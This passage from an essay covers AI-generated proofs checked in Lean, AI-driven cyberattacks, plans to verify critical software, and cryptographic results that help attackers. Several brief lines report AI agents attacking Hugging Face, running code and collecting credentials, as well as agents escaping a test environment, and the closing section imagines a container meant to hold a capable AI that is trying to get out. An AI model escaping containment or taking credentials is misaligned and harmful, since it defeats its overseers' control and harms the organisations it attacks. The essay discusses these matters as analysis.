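For x = 1,000,000 this limit is about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is off by 130, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an online fact check. The fact check also gives an example of why testing isn't enough. The estimate, li(x), is too high for every x tested up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

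Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of Lean. Experts usually need months to check a proof of something this significant, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). This time the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof in about a day. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局* (2026), describes how they worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier for any AI-written Lean proof:

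1. **Is the statement right?** Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, which number theorists and Lean experts had examined many times.
2. **Does all the code compile?** This takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people managed it, and their exported proof files were identical.
3. **Did the author change a definition or add an axiom?** The checkers stated the hypothesis again in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the proof was of the same statement.
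4. **Could a flaw in Lean's kernel have let a false proof through?** Several independently written kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.

This is the best evidence so far that people can accept an important result from an AI without trusting the AI or following its argument. It went smoothly partly because many people had already examined the statement being proved, whereas perhaps only one engineer has read the specification of a particular water tank.

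OpenAI's October release shows what happens without that preparation. It gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which Kang and Kim say fell into 372 families. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but only about 45% of the papers came with code a computer could check, according to Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems.

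Some of the formal results also needed more review. One, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, was that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI's catalogue listed its review status as unchecked. Ignoring smaller factors, this result limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to x to about x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis limits it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, those limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million. Alpöge's proof superseded the result about six weeks later.

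### What the theorems changed outside mathematics

Many people asked whether the Riemann proof would break encryption, since some encryption relies on prime numbers. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg answers that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

Testing whether a number is prime shows why a proof can matter so little in practice. Alpöge also proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It guarantees that a well-known test gives the right answer if a program runs it with every value up to 2(ln n)², where n is the number being tested. For a 2,048-bit number, that is about 4 million values. But programs already run a similar test with about 40 random values, which leaves less than one chance in a trillion trillion of wrongly accepting a number that isn't prime. Removing a risk that small isn't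 worth running 4 million trials instead of 40. Anyone who did want to rely on the hypothesis could have assumed it was true, because the program would have worked just as well before the proof.

The main effect is inside mathematics, where hundreds of theorems no longer need the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how, three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. That statement is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For bigger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. A computer can use a shortcut to find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in a few thousand steps. The theorem rules out any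 comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications. Most computer scientists already believed this, so the proof has not made their programs faster.

A new theorem about breaking codes does not necessarily make them easier to break. In late November rumours spread that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used encryption method RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces the rumours to six AI-generated papers from Google. According to Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger, the papers only proved how long an existing factoring method takes, which experts had already worked out using unproved assumptions. The method is no faster, and the recommended key lengths have not changed.

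The Riemann proof is only weeks old, and mathematicians may still find methods in it that are useful elsewhere. For now, they know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone has read the proof's 17 million lines. Alice's design, with its thermite, would have left them in nearly the same position.

AI's success has changed how some mathematicians work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, mentions that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean hadn't yet verified it.

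The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has also changed what people expect of AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that people had long named this problem as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at improving AI.

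This is consistent with what he had Bob say. The theorem may be of little use even if the ability to prove it is very important.

### Attacks that verified software would stop

Checked software has more direct uses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers are using AI agents built to test an organisation's own defences. The agents search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. They can take just minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

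How much a proof would help depends on how the attacker gets in:

| Way in | What a proof could do |
|---|---|
| A memory error in a program | Rule it out in all the code that the proof covers |
| An interface that doesn't ask who is calling | Help only if the specification requires permission for every request |
| A stolen password or forgotten key | Limit what the key opens, but not stop a thief from using it |
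| A deceived employee | Very little, because the software does what an authorised person asked |
| Hardware that doesn't behave as the model assumes | Nothing until somebody corrects the model |
| A weak encryption method | Nothing, because a perfect implementation has the same weakness |

Many attacks combine several methods. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and collected login credentials. Verified software might have stopped them from running the code. But once they had valid credentials, even perfect software would have let them in wherever those credentials were accepted.

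The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This doesn't support the idea that a lack of proofs is today's main problem. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cites IBM for the claim that human error causes most data breaches. Removing an old password also takes much less work than proving a program correct.

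The direction of cyberattacks strengthens the case for verification. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He warned that attackers could now find long-tolerated flaws on a once-unimaginable scale, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours.

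An example with invented figures shows why proofs become more valuable as attackers improve. Suppose an attacker tries three independent ways into a company. A software flaw works with probability 50%, a stolen password with 20%, and deceiving an employee with 20%. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%

If verified software removes the first way in, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If better AI then raises the success rate of the software attack to 95%, the ordinary company's risk rises to about 97%, while the verified company's stays at 36%. But if AI also gets better at stealing passwords and deceiving people, and each of those works 40% of the time, the verified company's risk rises to 64%, almost as high as the ordinary company's was at the start.

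### Plans to verify critical software

Companies working on formal methods have begun to raise tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital. Some people in the field want to rewrite all the world's important software to be secure by construction, which means producing each program and its proof together.

The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code. Verifying it by hand at the seL4 rate of about 435 lines per person-year would take some 92,000 person-years. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries suggest that AI can do most of this work, though most of those proofs only rule out crashes.

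The work also continues for as long as the code changes. When developers patch a thousand flaws in a month, somebody has to repair any proof that no longer fits the code. AI can probably do this at little expense. If a patch changes what the program is supposed to do, people also have to review the new specification.

Rewriting a program has an advantage over verifying the old one, because the AI can choose a design that is easy to prove correct. But other software may depend on undocumented behavior in the old program. If the specification omits that behavior, the new program can satisfy the specification and still break the other software.

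ARIA has chosen a narrower goal for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. A funding call that closed in July 2026 asked for the "most ambitious, security-critical systems" that people can verify today. Teams on one track would build and verify important components, and teams on the other would test such systems by attacking them. If the attackers get through a verified component, people can find out whether the gap was in the specification, the model or unverified code. If skilled attackers with strong AI keep failing, that would be better evidence about the size of those gaps than any argument.

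If a person-year costs £100,000, the programme's £59 million budget would pay for 590 person-years, enough to verify about 257,000 lines of code at the seL4 rate, or 0.6% of the Linux kernel. The budget also has to pay for the programme's tools. ARIA is therefore counting on AI to make proofs much cheaper.

Choosing the right 0.6% to verify would still help a lot. A small program that every incoming message must pass through, such as the firewall Dalrymple has in mind for power grids, can protect millions of unverified lines of code behind it, though not from a message that arrives with a valid password.

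ARIA's website still lists possible uses in the physical world, including energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. One team ARIA funds has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and has built mathematical models of those chains. The team is now testing its tools with companies, so it is too early to know whether the tools will get more medicines delivered on time.

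### Correct outputs that help attackers

A proof that an answer is correct doesn't make the answer safe to release. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can forge the owner's signature. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on older 1,024-bit keys cheaper, so anyone still using those keys is now easier to attack. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

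Few outputs are easier to check than the factors of a key. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle computer chips to factor RSA-896, a number set as a public challenge. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). This harmed nobody, since RSA keys in practical use have at least about 2,000 bits, according to Scientific American. But the same check would also accept the factors of a bank's key, which could be used to do harm.

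Checking makes outputs like these more dangerous. A thief can use only correct factors, so a checker that rejects wrong ones makes the output more useful to the thief. The tank's specification protects people because it describes the harm, an overflow, whereas a specification that requires only a correct factorisation doesn't describe any harm. To block dangerous factorisations, people would have to add a rule about which keys are in use and who owns them.

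Such a rule is even harder to write for new mathematics, because nobody knows in advance what a theorem will make possible. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude, with proofs in Lean. They are about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers are based on lattices. Three of the papers support the security of this encryption, and the fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so nobody could carry it out. But a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers before publication expects researchers to make the attack more efficient. One of the standards already protects about 70% of the browser traffic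 that reaches the internet company Cloudflare.

Lean confirmed that these proofs establish their formal statements, but, according to Anthropic, only AI models have compared the statements with the papers. If a model had misstated a result that supports the encryption, people might rely on security that nobody had proved.

The same ability can protect people if they use it early enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature method. HAWK had survived two rounds of a US government competition to choose new standards, but its developer withdrew it soon after the attack. The flaw was in the mathematical design, so a formally verified HAWK program would have had it too. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that AI could hardly have become good at breaking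 codes at a better time, because people are still choosing the new standards. In the best case, they will gain real confidence in the methods that survive.

Checking a proof doesn't show whether a new attack will do good or harm, which depends on who hears of it first and how quickly everyone else can switch to something stronger.

AI's discoveries about encryption have already affected government policy. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI's ability to solve hard mathematical problems has "real implications" for the systems that secure digital communications, but that the discoveries AI companies had disclosed posed no immediate and widespread threat. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the NSA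 told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed a faster transition.

This somewhat supports Christiano's view that AI can help by demonstrating danger convincingly. A claim that an AI could break a code is easy to dismiss as marketing, but anyone can check the factors of a number. So far, though, the demonstration has only persuaded governments to replace encryption methods, which protects people against one use of AI and leaves the companies free to build stronger systems.

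### Outputs without a useful theorem

The successes in mathematics all began with a question that somebody had already asked. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems, and the Riemann hypothesis is 167 years old. They don't answer Bob's point that most of MIRI's research consists of thinking up the theorems. Some other valuable outputs also have no theorem that would settle whether they are any good:

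- **New concepts.** An AI could propose a definition of deception and prove a hundred things about it. None of those proofs would establish that it covers the cases people care about.
- **Facts that depend on observation.** A proof can establish that a conclusion follows from the data in a drug trial, but somebody still has to run the trial.
- **Plans that depend on how people react.** A government might want to know which offer would persuade a rival to slow its AI development. A theorem about an idealised rival would tell it little.
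- **Explanations.** People want to understand why an AI behaves as it does, and a valid proof may teach them nothing.

Several of these are closer to what Yudkowsky would call pivotal than anything AI has proved so far. Verified software could make a powerful model harder to steal, but it doesn't stop competitors who can train a dangerous AI themselves.

The more modest claim, that many checked outputs add up to real protection, is easier to test. Researchers could have a large number of similar companies switch to verified software in random order, then compare break-ins at those that had switched with break-ins at those that hadn't. If break-ins fell by nearly half, as in the example with three ways in, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If the total hardly changed because attackers turned to passwords and deception, that would count heavily against it. The count would have to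 include every kind of break-in, because a fall in those that exploit memory errors could hide a rise in the others.

A proof would support the stronger claim only if it changed what people can safely do with advanced AI. One example would be a verified container that held an AI at least as capable as the one whose agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, while that AI tried its best to get out. Another would be an agreement between rival states to limit AI training, signed because each could verify what the other's chips were doing. If AI kept proving famous conjectures for years and neither of these happened, Bob's objection would look stronger than it does now.
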